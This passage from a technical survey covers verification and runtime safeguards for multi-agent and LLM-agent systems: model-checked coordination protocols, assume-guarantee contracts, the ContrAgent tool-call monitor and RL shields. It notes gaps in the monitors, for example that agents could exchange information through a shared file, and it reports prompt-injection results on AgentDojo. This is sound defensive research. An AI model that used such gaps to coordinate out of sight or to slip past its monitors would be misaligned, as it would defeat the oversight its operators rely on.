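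TLC checks four main properties: two agents never hold the same lock at once, the system never deadlocks, and when all agents have finished, every lock has been released and every message read. If a property fails, TLC returns a run that violates it. The model uses this counterexample to edit the protocol, and the cycle repeats until TLC finds no violation.

In one typical fault, a coordinator stops after receiving the expected number of messages. If a tool call fails, a worker repeats part of its job and sends another message, which no agent is left to receive. In a task where seven agents produce a survey paper, a fault like this blocked three other agents. The model needed two repairs, after which TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

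Xia and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. The scenarios include software development, medical consultation, drug discovery and the dining philosophers problem, a classic exercise in sharing locks. Each task has three to seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted and repaired the protocols.

All 48 protocols eventually passed. Thirty passed at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 needed between one and four repairs each, and deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. All nine tasks with locks but no messages passed at the first attempt because the model took the locks in a fixed order, a well-known way to prevent deadlock. Each final check took less than a minute.

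A pass holds only within the search limits, which by default allowed three waiting messages per channel. TLC also did not check liveness, since a reviewer is allowed to keep rejecting drafts. In five cases the search took too long, and the repair was to lower the limit on waiting messages or simplify how agents retry. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications can remove behaviour the task needs, so the guarantee covers a different protocol from the intended one.

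At runtime, each agent has its own part of the protocol in its prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock operation that isn't on the agent's list of permitted operations, and only one agent can hold a lock at a time. The monitor does not enforce the order of steps, so an agent can take two permitted locks in the wrong order, or wait for a message at the wrong time, and cause a deadlock that the verified protocol excludes. The monitor also checks only coordination operations, so agents could still exchange information through their other tools, for example by leaving notes in a shared file.

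Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others in simulations of all 48 tasks, injecting one or two faults into some runs. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs per row. In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress.

| Coordination | Objectives met, on average | Runs with all objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
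| Protocol in prompt, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in prompt, without monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator performs all lock and channel operations | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but was much worse at finishing tasks, because it could not adapt when a tool call failed unexpectedly. If the monitor also checked the order of steps, it might prevent more deadlocks, but this result suggests it could stop agents from recovering. In the chat room, 61.2% of agents' tool calls were for a resource that another agent held.

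With the weaker GPT-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor or the mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements. The monitor rejected 1,354 invalid operations by GPT-5-mini agents and 2,350 by GPT-5-nano agents. No run with the monitor or the mediator had a lock violation.

In a separate experiment on 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues measured the value of the model checking by running agents under the same monitor with either a protocol that had passed TLC or a version that had not. Deadlocks and livelocks fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was larger when the researchers injected faults, which make agents retry. Some runs still got stuck with a protocol that TLC had found free of deadlock.

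Checking messages against a protocol can also make results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two agents negotiate over two goods that they valued differently. A program checked each offer before delivery, for example to confirm that the turn number was correct and that the shares added up to no more than the whole. They measured efficiency as the deal's total value to both agents divided by the highest possible total.

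With two small Llama models and 30 trials per condition, all negotiations in the prescribed format ended in agreement, whether or not the program checked the messages. Checking reduced the standard deviation of efficiency from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the other, though the second difference could easily be chance. Average efficiency changed little, from 0.758 to 0.782 for the first model and from 0.835 to 0.828 for the second. Even with every message checked, the agents missed about a fifth of the available value.

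## Contracts and what each component may assume of the others

A protocol can make one purchasing agent wait for the other to report a balance, but the waiting agent still relies on that balance being right. A contract makes this kind of reliance explicit by pairing an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee.

Suppose a purchasing agent reads the shared balance and then pays. It can guarantee that its payment won't overdraw the account only if nobody else lowers the balance in between. By writing this assumption down, the designer can see the fault in the original pair of agents before either one runs, because neither agent guarantees what the other assumes. The agents can provide this guarantee by each taking a lock before reading the balance and releasing it after paying.

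### The chain rule

The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that every system that contains component C and satisfies A also satisfies G, the definition in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013). A component that assumes nothing has "true" in place of A. If one component relies on another, their contracts combine as follows:

- ⟨true⟩ C_1 ⟨R⟩
- ⟨R⟩ C_2 ⟨G⟩
- therefore ⟨true⟩ C_1 ∥ C_2 ⟨G⟩, where C_1 ∥ C_2 is the synchronized product.

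The rule holds because any system that contains both components contains C_1, so it satisfies R. It also contains C_2 and satisfies R, so it satisfies G. A third component may then rely on both R and G. The same argument extends to any number of components, provided the designer can order them so that each relies only on earlier ones.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) applies the rule to two-phase commit, a database protocol. Several resource managers each handle part of a transaction, and a transaction manager decides whether to commit or abort it. No two resource managers may disagree about the outcome. R is the condition that the transaction manager commits only after every resource manager has reported that it is prepared, and never orders both a commit and an abort. The transaction manager guarantees R without assuming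 anything. The resource managers guarantee agreement if R holds, because a resource manager can abort by itself only before it reports that it is prepared.

The method saves work when R is much simpler than C_1. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that a suitable R always exists for its version of the rule, but the proof uses the whole of the other component as the assumption, which saves nothing. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, call the similar result for their rule insignificant for this reason. Still, good assumptions can make a large difference. Dardik and Kang used contracts, with some manual work, to verify a protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB, and they report that the protocol is beyond all existing automatic techniques of this kind.

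### Replacing one component

A contract (A, G) refines a contract (A′, G′) if a component that meets the first can stand in for one that meets the second. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, state this as two conditions:

- A′ implies A, so the new component assumes no more than the old one.
- Wherever A′ holds, G implies G′, so the new component guarantees no less.

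Suppose that under its contract, robot 1 must leave the passage within a minute of entering, provided that robot 2 stays out meanwhile. A new robot that leaves within 40 seconds under the same assumption is a valid replacement. One that leaves within 20 seconds but also needs the lights on is not, because no contract guarantees that the lights will be on.

Contracts are useful for components that engineers expect to retrain, because the proofs about the other components depend only on robot 1's contract, not on its policy. After retraining, engineers only need to show that the new policy meets the contract. A filter on the robot's actions may enforce part of the guarantee, and tests can give evidence for the rest, but the contract itself provides neither enforcement nor evidence.

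Abadi and Lamport add that explicit contracts are mainly worthwhile when a component's designers don't know where it will be used. If a component serves only one known system, its designers can check it directly against the other parts of that system.

The same algebra can produce the contract of a component that doesn't exist yet. In an emergency-braking example from Narter and colleagues, a car is d metres from an obstacle and must stay at least a metre away, so its speed in the next second must be at most d − 1 metres per second. Under its contract, the vehicle's speed differs from the commanded speed by at most 0.5 metres per second. The missing supervisor must therefore never command more than d − 1.5 metres per second. The computed contract can be stricter than necessary, because the method gives up some exactness to keep the formulas manageable.

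The example also shows how an assumption can be too weak. The supervisor must let the car move again and again, so it has to assume that the road is clear again and again. In an earlier version, the only assumption was that the "urgent" and "warning" signals each turn off again and again. That can be true even if the signals alternate forever, so that one is always on and the car never moves. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both signals are off at the same time, again and again.

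### When the assumptions run in a circle

Components often can't be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones, because they rely on each other. Suppose two agents each promise to eventually send their results if the other does. If neither ever sends anything, both promises hold, because each agent's assumption about the other is false.

Abadi and Lamport show that circular reasoning about components' guarantees can work in one case and fail in another. Two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0. The first process also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and the second guarantees the reverse, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

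The two cases differ because "always 0" is a safety property and "eventually 1" is a liveness property. To break "always 0", one process would have to change its variable first, while its own assumption still held, but there is no moment at which a process breaks "eventually 1".

Safety alone is not enough if components act in the same step. Suppose two agents choose a number simultaneously, and each promises "if you choose 0, I choose 0". The pair (0, 0) satisfies both promises, but so does (1, 1). Similarly, if two robots each promise to stay out of the passage in this step provided the other does, both can enter and collide without breaking a promise. Jonsson and Tsay point out in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* that two plain implications, each assuming the other's conclusion, prove neither conclusion, because neither assumption can be established first.

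Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published the usual repair in 1981, which requires each guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. The guarantee must hold at the start unconditionally, and whenever the assumption has held through step n, the guarantee must hold through step n + 1.

If all assumptions and guarantees are safety properties, induction on time shows that the circular argument is now sound. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both have held through step n, then each agent's assumption has held through step n, so both guarantees hold through step n + 1. They therefore hold forever. The pair (1, 1) is no longer possible, because each agent must choose 0 in the first step whatever the other chooses.

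According to Abadi and Lamport, this stronger contract is usually no harder to meet than the weaker one. A component could benefit from the weaker contract only by correctly predicting that its assumption would fail and breaking its guarantee before that happened. The exception is a component that sees the other's choice within the same step and copies it. It can guarantee "if you choose 0, I choose 0" but can't meet the stronger contract. If only one of the two components does this, the designer can order it second within the step and apply the chain rule there.

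Another of Abadi and Lamport's examples shows why circular contracts are useful. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. One process changes only a, when a > b, and the other changes only b, when b > a. Suppose each process first copies the other's number and later subtracts the copy, which could be out of date by then, as with the purchasing agents' balance. The first process subtracts the right amount if b never changes while a is larger. The second process keeps b fixed during that time if its own copy of a is still correct. The reasoning is circular but sound, because the first wrong subtraction would require an earlier wrong subtraction.

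The repair doesn't help the two agents that wait for each other's results. Abadi and Lamport's main theorem allows liveness in the guarantees, but in practice it requires the assumptions to be safety properties. One remedy is to state the promises in terms of time, as *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) does for computer networks. If each agent promises to send within one step of receiving the other's message, tracing the messages back shows that one agent has to send first without having received anything. The designer can then make one agent's promise to send unconditional and apply the chain rule.

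A sound rule can also be too weak to prove every true property. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* found that several established rules fail to prove some simple true properties, typically liveness properties, and proposed a circular rule without this limitation.

### Interface automata

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger's interface automata encode what a component assumes about the others. Each automaton divides its actions into inputs, outputs and internal steps. If a state has no step for some input, the component assumes that no other component will send that input in that state. A state in the product of two automata is an error state if one component can send an output that is an input of the other, but the other can't accept it in that state.

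Two components are compatible if some environment can keep them from reaching an error. Suppose an order agent receives "order" or "cancel" from customers. After "order" it sends "charge" to a payment agent, and after "cancel" it sends "refund". The payment agent accepts only "charge", so "refund" causes an error. The two agents are still compatible, because they never reach that error if customers never cancel. This condition becomes an assumption of the pair, and the designer can check whether it is acceptable.

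An algorithm finds this assumption by deleting states, much like the algorithm for computing supervisors. It starts from the error states and treats outputs and internal steps as uncontrollable events. The components are compatible if the start state remains. If the order agent could send a refund without receiving "cancel" first, the algorithm would delete the start state too.

In a synchronized product, a robot's "enter" is a shared event, which the lock can block. If "enter" is instead an output, the robot can send it while the lock is taken, which is an error. To avoid this, the robot has to wait for an input from the lock that grants it entry. A language-model agent modelled loosely, as able to send any message at any time, is compatible only with partners that can always receive every message.

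As before, a refined component makes weaker assumptions about its inputs and stronger guarantees about its outputs. *A generalised theory of Interface Automata, component compatibility and error* criticizes theories built on this approach for checking compatibility between two components at a time, which does not scale to systems with many components. Its own theory keeps the error states in the model instead of deleting them.

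### Contracts on a language-model agent's tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that uses contracts to check a language-model agent's sequence of tool calls while it works. The assumption is what the environment must provide, such as valid authorization data from a policy service. The guarantee is what the agent must do in return, such as issuing refunds only within the authorized limit. Other agents' actions count as part of the environment.

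The designer writes both parts in a temporal logic for finite sequences, with operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document for a human to review. Each formula corresponds to an automaton that advances with every call. Like FORGE's policies, these formulas can make an action depend on what came before, but they can also require a follow-up action, which FORGE's policies cannot.

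At any moment, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- Idle means that the assumption has failed for good, whatever happens next, so the contract no longer binds the agent. ContrAgent can withhold the input or tool result that would break the assumption, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.
- Fail means that the guarantee has failed for good while the assumption has not. ContrAgent stops the call before it runs. By default it blocks the call, but the designer can have it substitute a safe alternative or ask a human instead. The agent gets a message that explains the problem, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund.
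- Active covers everything else, and the call goes ahead. The agent may still have an obligation to fulfil.

If a contract requires a certain tool call as the next action, ContrAgent tells the agent so and rejects any other call. If the contract only requires a confirmation "eventually" (a liveness requirement), no call can violate it, so the end of the session serves as the deadline. ContrAgent reminds the agent when the session is about to end, and the verdict becomes fail if the confirmation still doesn't come.

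Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The procedures allow some tasks and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the test covered 40 tasks per domain with three trials.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
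|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's task completion rate fell to 68%, because a monitor can't make a weak agent more capable.

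The contracts covered less than these figures suggest. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught about 75% of them. They attribute the misses to missing contracts, not to errors in reading the calls. For the model used in the live test, the contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs in the replay, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test.

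On recorded attacks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used to test FORGE, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. It wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. The test favoured ContrAgent because the monitor took its list of legitimate recipients and other targets partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions. Replaying recorded runs also can't measure what an agent would do after a refusal. A version with contracts derived from recorded attacks reduced successful attacks to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same attacks. Most of the attacks that got through the first version involved no malicious tool call, for example because they only distracted the agent.

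The contracts can also reveal violations in runs that seem successful. On a customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it solved no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts without a violation rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

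Two of ContrAgent's three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software the system builds on. ContrAgent checks each contract separately and looks for conflicts between contracts, but it doesn't derive a guarantee for several agents from their individual contracts. Xiao and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Contracts for teams that train in parts

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) combines contracts for teams whose members have different abilities. In its main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as they would in chess. They must press plates that open gates until the king can reach a throne. An automaton describes the possible orders of these events.

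A contract covers one or more events. For each event, it specifies a time limit, a minimum probability of success, and which event the team should attempt next. The agent may assume that the earlier events have happened and that all other agents stay idle. It must then bring about its event with the required probability from every state the earlier events could have left the team in.

Because the requirement covers every such starting state, the probabilities multiply. A plan of six events, each with a success probability of at least 0.99, succeeds with a probability of at least 0.94. It doesn't matter which agent performs an event or whether the agents ever trained together. Contracts for different events can be combined freely as long as the assignment is feasible, which rules out, for example, having the knight hold down two plates at once.

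To synchronize the parts, each event has a small automaton with three states: the event may be needed later, it is possible now, or it is no longer needed. Klukas and Neary prove that, for any team plan of a certain standard form, the product of these automata behaves exactly like the plan. Karimadini and Lin had to test whether a given split preserves the task. Klukas and Neary's construction avoids this test by treating each occurrence of an event as a separate event, so an agent needs information only about the occurrences that affect its part.

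An optimizer chooses a route, an agent for each event and the required success probabilities so that the team needs as little further improvement as possible to reach its target. The agents then train on their events, and the optimizer runs again with their new success rates. In the maze, the king still succeeded at the first plate in only 1% of trials after about 940,000 training steps. The optimizer switched the team to another route and later gave two of its events to the knight. By the end, every event on the route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%, and the team completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary report.

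Klukas and Neary also tested their method on three other small grid worlds, with five training runs each. It succeeded in every final evaluation, while three other methods had varying success. In short timing tests, those methods took 7 to 11 times as long. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of contracts because the other methods trained neural networks, while theirs only filled in tables of values, a difference they acknowledge. The success rates are estimates from 128 trials per event, not proven lower bounds for the worst starting state.

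The main limitation is how little the agents interact. The team attempts only one event at a time, and idle agents must not block the others. The second condition holds in the maze because several pieces can share a square, but it would fail at the passage, where a robot idling inside keeps the other one out.

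## Shields that filter the joint actions of learning agents

Agents that learn by trial and error usually have to cause some harm before training can discourage it. The harm doesn't matter in a simulated maze, but a robot learning in a real warehouse would have to collide with others before it learned to avoid them. A shield prevents this by letting the agent take only actions after which safety can still be maintained. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard version, which applies the older idea of a supervisor to a component that is still learning.

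### Computing the states from which safety can be kept

The designer provides a safety property and a model of the environment. A program translates the property into an automaton that enters a bad state exactly when the run so far is a bad prefix. The model is a second automaton that lists what the environment may do after each action. It can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real environment can do.

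The program then takes the product of the two automata. Let Post(x, a) be the set of product states that may follow state x when the agent takes action a. The computation starts with W_0, the set of states in which the property is not yet violated, and repeats

W_{k+1} = {x in W_k : Post(x, a) ⊆ W_k for at least one action a}

until the set stops shrinking. The final set W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. In each state x of W, the shield allows the actions a with Post(x, a) ⊆ W. There is always at least one, so the agent never runs out of allowed actions. Unlike the algorithm for supervisors, this one has no step that keeps marked states within reach. A shielded robot may therefore stay safe without ever finishing its task.

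Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the computation with a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 98 litres is too high, because the tank could reach 100. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, 96 litres is too high for the same reason. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, three seconds before the tank could reach 100. It allows opening the valve at 93 litres, since the level can rise to at most 99 before the valve can close again.

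### Why any policy behind a shield is safe

Several shields can exist for the same property, because a shield may forbid more actions than the property requires. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, state the known result that exactly one of these shields is the most permissive. It allows an action in a state whenever at least one shield for the property does.

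Such a combination is safe for much the same reason that a union of controllable sets of runs is controllable. Every shield must keep the system in W, so if at least one shield allows an action, that action leads only to states where a safe action is still available.

The safety proof is by induction over the steps of a run. The system starts in W, and every allowed action leads to a state in W, so no run leaves W. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, the rewards or how likely each outcome is, so it covers the random actions of an untrained agent as well as the final policy. It would also cover a language-model agent that picks from the same list of actions.

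The proof requires that every action passes through the shield and that the model includes every real outcome. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses one kind of model error by computing shields for a set of possible transition probabilities.

A coarse model also makes the shield stricter. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if a violation could follow in some environment that fits the model. A coarser model fits more environments, so the shield may forbid actions that would never lead to a violation in the real one.

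### Masking an action or replacing it

A masking shield acts before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions. A replacing shield acts after the agent chooses, by substituting a safe action if the choice is unsafe. The harness for tool calls instead refused a call and waited for the next one.

Masking and replacing shields can use the same computation. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that a replacing shield only has to pick one action from the masking shield's list, preferably the agent's own choice if it is listed. Replacing works with any learning algorithm and even with a policy that has finished training. But according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can bias what the agent learns, because the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent chose.

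When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer must decide what reward the agent receives for the original action. The designer can punish the action, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or give it the reward that followed the replacement. With the second option, the agent may learn to choose unsafe actions because the shield replaces them with good ones. With either option, the final policy can contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

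Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one test, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 by 9 grid while another agent circled the centre. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the optimal path. Across their tests, shielded agents violated no safety property and did at least as well as unshielded ones, often after less training. These environments were simple, and the shields took at most two seconds to compute.

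### One shield for all agents

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues extend the method to several agents. They describe their work as the first to give multi-agent reinforcement learning safety guarantees expressed in temporal logic. Their central shield uses the same computation as the single-agent method, but applies it to joint actions.

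When both robots are waiting at the passage, a supervisor that disables one robot's part of a joint action can't stop them from entering together without also blocking a safe pair of actions. A masking shield that gives each robot its own list of allowed actions has the same problem. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoid it with a replacing shield, which receives both robots' choices before either moves, so it can reject the one unsafe pair and allow the other three.

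When a joint action is unsafe, the shield looks for a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action it changes receives a punishment. If both robots try to enter, changing either one's action is enough, so this rule doesn't determine which robot has to wait. A fixed priority order would always favour the same robot.

The criterion can also produce odd corrections. In the paper's running example, two agents stand next to each other in a row of six cells, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. If blue stays and orange moves left, the shield makes orange stay too. If they move towards each other, making both stay would change two actions, while sending one of them in the opposite direction would change only one action, so the criterion selects that correction.

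A central shield needs a lot of communication. At every step, it must track the parts of the joint state that matter for safety, collect every agent's proposed action and send back the actions to execute. No agent can act until it receives the reply.

The shield also takes a lot of computation, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and four agents have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

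Later work mostly tries to avoid this computation and the need for communication. Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each agent, which reduced computation time from hours to seconds in their case studies. But a central shield is useful for comparison because it can allow every safe joint action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses jointly controlled agents with a central shield as the upper reference for the rewards that separately shielded agents can reach.

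### Factored shields and their borders

To reduce the computation required, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and compute a shield for each one. These factored shields monitor whichever agents are currently in their region, up to a maximum the designer sets in advance.

Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the row and another covers cells 4 to 6. If orange tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3, the second shield must approve its request to leave and the first must approve its request to join. If blue stays in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request to join, and orange stays in cell 4 even if the second shield has approved its departure. The other agents in the second region are still safe, because that shield never lets one of them into cell 4 before orange has left.

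The main test placed two agents on each of four grid maps, and each agent had to reach its own target. An agent received 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for a move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent ignores the others except in situations where conflicts occur. After 1,000 training episodes, the researchers evaluated each policy for 10 episodes and averaged the results over 10 runs. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions.

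| Map | Collisions without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The shields prevent collisions by construction, so the test mainly measures how much reward the agents lose by using them. With the central shield, agents lost almost no reward, and they earned more on three maps. Agents with factored shields earned less than those with the central one on every map, partly because they lose time at the borders. The large gain on the MIT map is weak evidence for shielding, because a simpler algorithm, independent Q-learning, earned 77.3 there without a shield and had no collisions.

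In a second test, four agents had to cross an open area. This was too many agents for a central shield. The agents learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that trains neural networks. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. Agents with factored shields never collided. But in the second task the unshielded agents earned higher rewards, because each collision deducted only one point.

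Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields make computation much easier only if few agents are ever in the same region at once. If a region has to handle ten agents at once, its shield must cover all ten, which makes it as hard to compute as a central shield for a region of that size.

### Shields that merge and split

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) addresses the delays at borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one that uses all of their states, and this shield splits again when they move apart. A program computes the shields while the system runs, and recomputes a shield when it expires or when an agent is about to leave the area the shield covers.

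On grid maps with four agents, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. Dynamic shields also work in spaces without boundaries, where it is impossible to compute factored shields for every region in advance. In one such task, 12 agents had to spread out to their targets. Agents trained with a penalty for collisions averaged 38.2 collisions and earned a reward of −141. Agents with dynamic shields had no collisions and earned −129. Control barrier functions, a method from control theory that restricts movement near unsafe states, also prevented every collision, with a reward of −138.

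The limited lookahead weakens the guarantee because a state can be safe for k steps and still make a later violation unavoidable. In the water tank, a shield with a two-second lookahead would allow opening the valve at 94 litres. The level could reach 98 litres in that time, which is still safe. But the valve must then stay open for another second, and a newly computed shield has no action that is certain to prevent an overflow.

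Xiao and colleagues' proof that every step is safe covers only the lifetime of a single shield. It doesn't show that the next shield always starts from a state where the agents can still be kept safe. Brorholt and colleagues make the same criticism. The gap doesn't matter if k is large enough for the agents to reach a state where they can stay safely, such as a standstill away from the others. The agents in the tests above had a brake action, which makes such a state easier to reach.

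In another test, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake action and had the shields use a model learned from 300,000 trial runs. The share of steps without a collision fell from 100% but stayed above 90%. The test changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from errors in the learned model.

Merging also has the same limits as a central shield. Nearby agents have to share their states and proposed actions, and if all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central one. Brorholt and colleagues avoid both problems by computing a complete shield for each agent before deployment, and these shields need no communication afterwards.

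### Penalties and limits that hold on average

A common alternative to a shield is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an agent violates a safety rule. This requires no model of the environment, but the agent has to cause violations to learn about the penalty, and it may still accept a small risk of violation if the expected reward is high enough.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested whether a larger penalty prevents collisions. With independent Q-learning, no penalty they tried reliably eliminated collisions on all four maps, and larger penalties made the agents take longer to reach their targets. On two maps, the agents learned to stop trying to reach their targets. With CQ-learning, a fairly small penalty removed most but not all collisions.

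Designers can also set a limit and let the training process find the right penalty. Let R be the total reward in an episode, C the total cost and d the limit on the cost. The task is to maximize the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below d. The usual method trains the agents to maximize the average of

R − λ(C − d)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty per unit of cost. After each episode, the program updates λ to max(0, λ + α(C − d)) for a small step size α. The penalty therefore rises after episodes that exceed the limit and falls after the others.

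This method can handle coupling constraints. If C is the total spending of several agents, the same λ penalizes each unit that any of them spends from the shared budget. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to two opposing players whose decisions are linked by a common constraint.

What the method guarantees follows from the update rule. Each update raises λ by at least α(C − d), or lowers it by at most the corresponding amount. Adding up K updates gives

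average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (αK)

so the average cost meets the limit in the long run if λ grows more slowly than K. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this form for its training method. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies agents under several coupled constraints, likewise analyses the violation averaged over episodes. Neither result limits the cost of a single episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that agents may violate even the average limit until training has converged.

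Suppose the two purchasing agents get a fresh balance of 100 each day. On 90 days out of 100, only one of them makes a payment of 80. On the other 10 days, both do. Their average spending is

(90 × 80 + 10 × 160) / 100 = 88

which is below the limit of 100. Yet on 10 days they overdraw the account by 60. Because the average is below the limit, λ tends to fall, and the training process has no lasting reason to prevent the double payments.

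Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the size of this problem for five standard algorithms on three simulated single-agent navigation tasks. The cost limit was 25 per episode. In the worst 10% of episodes, the cost averaged between 110 and 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, which is the standard the method is meant to meet. The clearest case of a misleading average was an algorithm called CPO. On one task, its mean cost was 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the best algorithms' reward.

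Focusing training on the worst episodes did not solve the problem on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, including one that showed the agent how much of its budget remained and penalized it once the budget was gone. As the constraints became stricter, rewards fell towards zero, but the worst episodes stayed far above the limit. On two tasks in which simulated robots had to move without exceeding a speed limit, similar methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept the reward high. The difference seems to depend on whether the agent can often find episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

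A limit on the average is reasonable for quantities that can balance out, such as energy use over a month, but not for collisions or for an account that must never be overdrawn. Never overdrawing the account is a safety property if the state includes the balance, so a shield can enforce it. On each of the 10 days with two payments, a central shield would let one through and replace the other, provided it knew both amounts before releasing either.

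## Local filters for agents that cannot communicate

A central shield has to receive every agent's proposed action before it can allow any of them. Robots out of radio range can't send theirs, and a car that has to brake may not have time to wait. In these cases, each agent needs its own filter, which gives it a local mask, the set of actions it may choose from at that moment whatever the others are about to do.

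### Why separate masks permit a rectangle

If each agent i chooses independently from the actions in its mask M_i, the possible joint actions are exactly those in the Cartesian product M_1 × M_2 × … × M_n. This product is called a rectangle for any number of agents, because with two agents it forms a rectangle in the table of joint actions. The masks are safe only if every joint action in the rectangle is safe, but the set of all safe joint actions may not be a rectangle.

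Adalat and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. For two robots at the passage, 1 would mean entering and 0 would mean waiting.

| Filter | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | depends on agent 2 | depends on agent 1 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Agent 2 gives way | 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
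| Agent 1 gives way | 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) |
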